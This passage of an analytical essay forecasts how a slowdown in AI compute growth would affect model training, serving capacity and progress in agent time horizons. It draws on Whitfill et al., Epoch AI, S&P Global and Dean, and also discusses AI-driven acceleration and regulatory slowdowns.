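The developer can keep its training runs growing at the same rate for two years after the slowdown begins, but in the second year it has no extra compute for customers or experiments. Epoch AI similarly estimates that training compute could keep growing 5x a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slows. Google has said that it prioritizes DeepMind's research over some cloud sales, so a slowdown could affect serving first.

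Forecasters disagree about how companies will divide their chips. Dean expects the leading company to use only about 20% of its compute for outside customers by the end of 2027. Another 20% would go to training runs, 20% to generating training data and 35% to experiments, with most of the rest running AI researchers. S&P Global instead expects serving to rise from 44% of combined spending on training and serving in 2025 to 61% in 2030 (532 ÷ 868).

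Dean's forecast describes a single company racing to automate its research, while S&P Global's covers a whole market. Google does research and also serves models, so growth in its serving capacity depends heavily on how it splits compute between the two. If total compute grew 10x while serving's share fell from 50% to 20%, compute for serving would grow only 4x.

### How much would slower growth delay AI progress?

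*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate.

In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Developers find those algorithms through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas can get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, the result is

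growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where both rates count doublings per year and c is a constant. By the researchers' estimates, 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45%, and in the long run 1% more experimental compute makes algorithms 0.95% better. That gives c = 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.9.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (167 working hours, or 7.4 doublings) takes 4.3 years. If compute doubled half as often, the same increase would take 8.6 years.

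Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, agents would manage one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would increase from four years to seven if the agents had to succeed 80% of the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

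The evidence that c stays constant is limited. The researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relationship was nearly linear on a logarithmic scale, but it levelled off for the largest models. When they allowed for that, the delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

Progress can also speed up without faster growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that scores on its capabilities index have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. It estimates that training compute grew 5x a year throughout. The index doesn't measure time horizons, but the faster rise suggests that a new method can change c. However, reasoning models need more serving capacity for each answer.

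*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* counters the pessimists by arguing that algorithms and chips would keep improving even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms improve about 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, so effective compute would still grow about 4.2x a year (3 × 1.4).

Whether that holds depends on whether algorithms can keep improving 3x a year without more and larger experiments. They can't in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where improvement eventually slows to 1.4^0.95 = 1.38x a year if experimental compute grows only 1.4x a year. The table extrapolates both cases.

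| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 5x a year | 3x | 15x | 10 months |
| Flat investment, algorithms keep pace | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 1.6 years |
| Flat investment, algorithms need experiments | 1.4x | 1.38x | 1.9x | 3.5 years |

Even in the optimistic case, a tenfold increase would take almost twice as long as it does now. Past trends give the pessimists some support. Lohn and Musser report that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. But the current rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

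### Could AI speed up its own build-out?

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute, rather than researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems could replace researchers and make good use of existing chips, each improvement could help produce the next. Economists and AI researchers call the extreme version a software-only singularity because it needs no new hardware. The model's assumption rules out this scenario, so its results are not evidence against it.

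AI could raise serving capacity soonest by improving software, because that needs no new chips or buildings. Second Thoughts argues that AI began to accelerate its own development in 2026, and reports that several Google DeepMind engineers threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's Claude for Google's own tools. The threats are good evidence that engineers value coding agents, but they don't measure how much faster the agents make models or serving systems.

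AI will probably help less with chips in the near term. AI 2027 describes AI automating much of AI research, but even in that scenario Dean expects AI-designed chips to raise the average chip's efficiency in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. That 9% gain would provide about a tenth of the doublings needed for 2.5x yearly growth (log 1.09 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 0.09). Chipmakers would also have to wait for factory space to produce a good new design.

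Robots and better planning could shorten construction. If AI halved the four to five years it takes to build a new chip factory, one started in early 2028 could open by mid-2030, within the period on Google's slide. Epoch AI calls such effects very speculative and doesn't expect shorter lead times to prevent a slowdown. But its *AI in 2030* lists large-scale automation of research among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

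### A deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also slow growth on purpose. The same report counts tight regulation as a credible risk to the trend. Satariano and colleagues describe protests against data centres in many American communities and a growing national movement against the technology industry.

The effect on serving would depend on what a rule restricted. A limit on new data centres would slow both training and serving. A pause in training alone would free up chips to serve customers, so serving capacity could jump at first. But distilling smaller models also requires training, so a long pause would cut off that source of growth.
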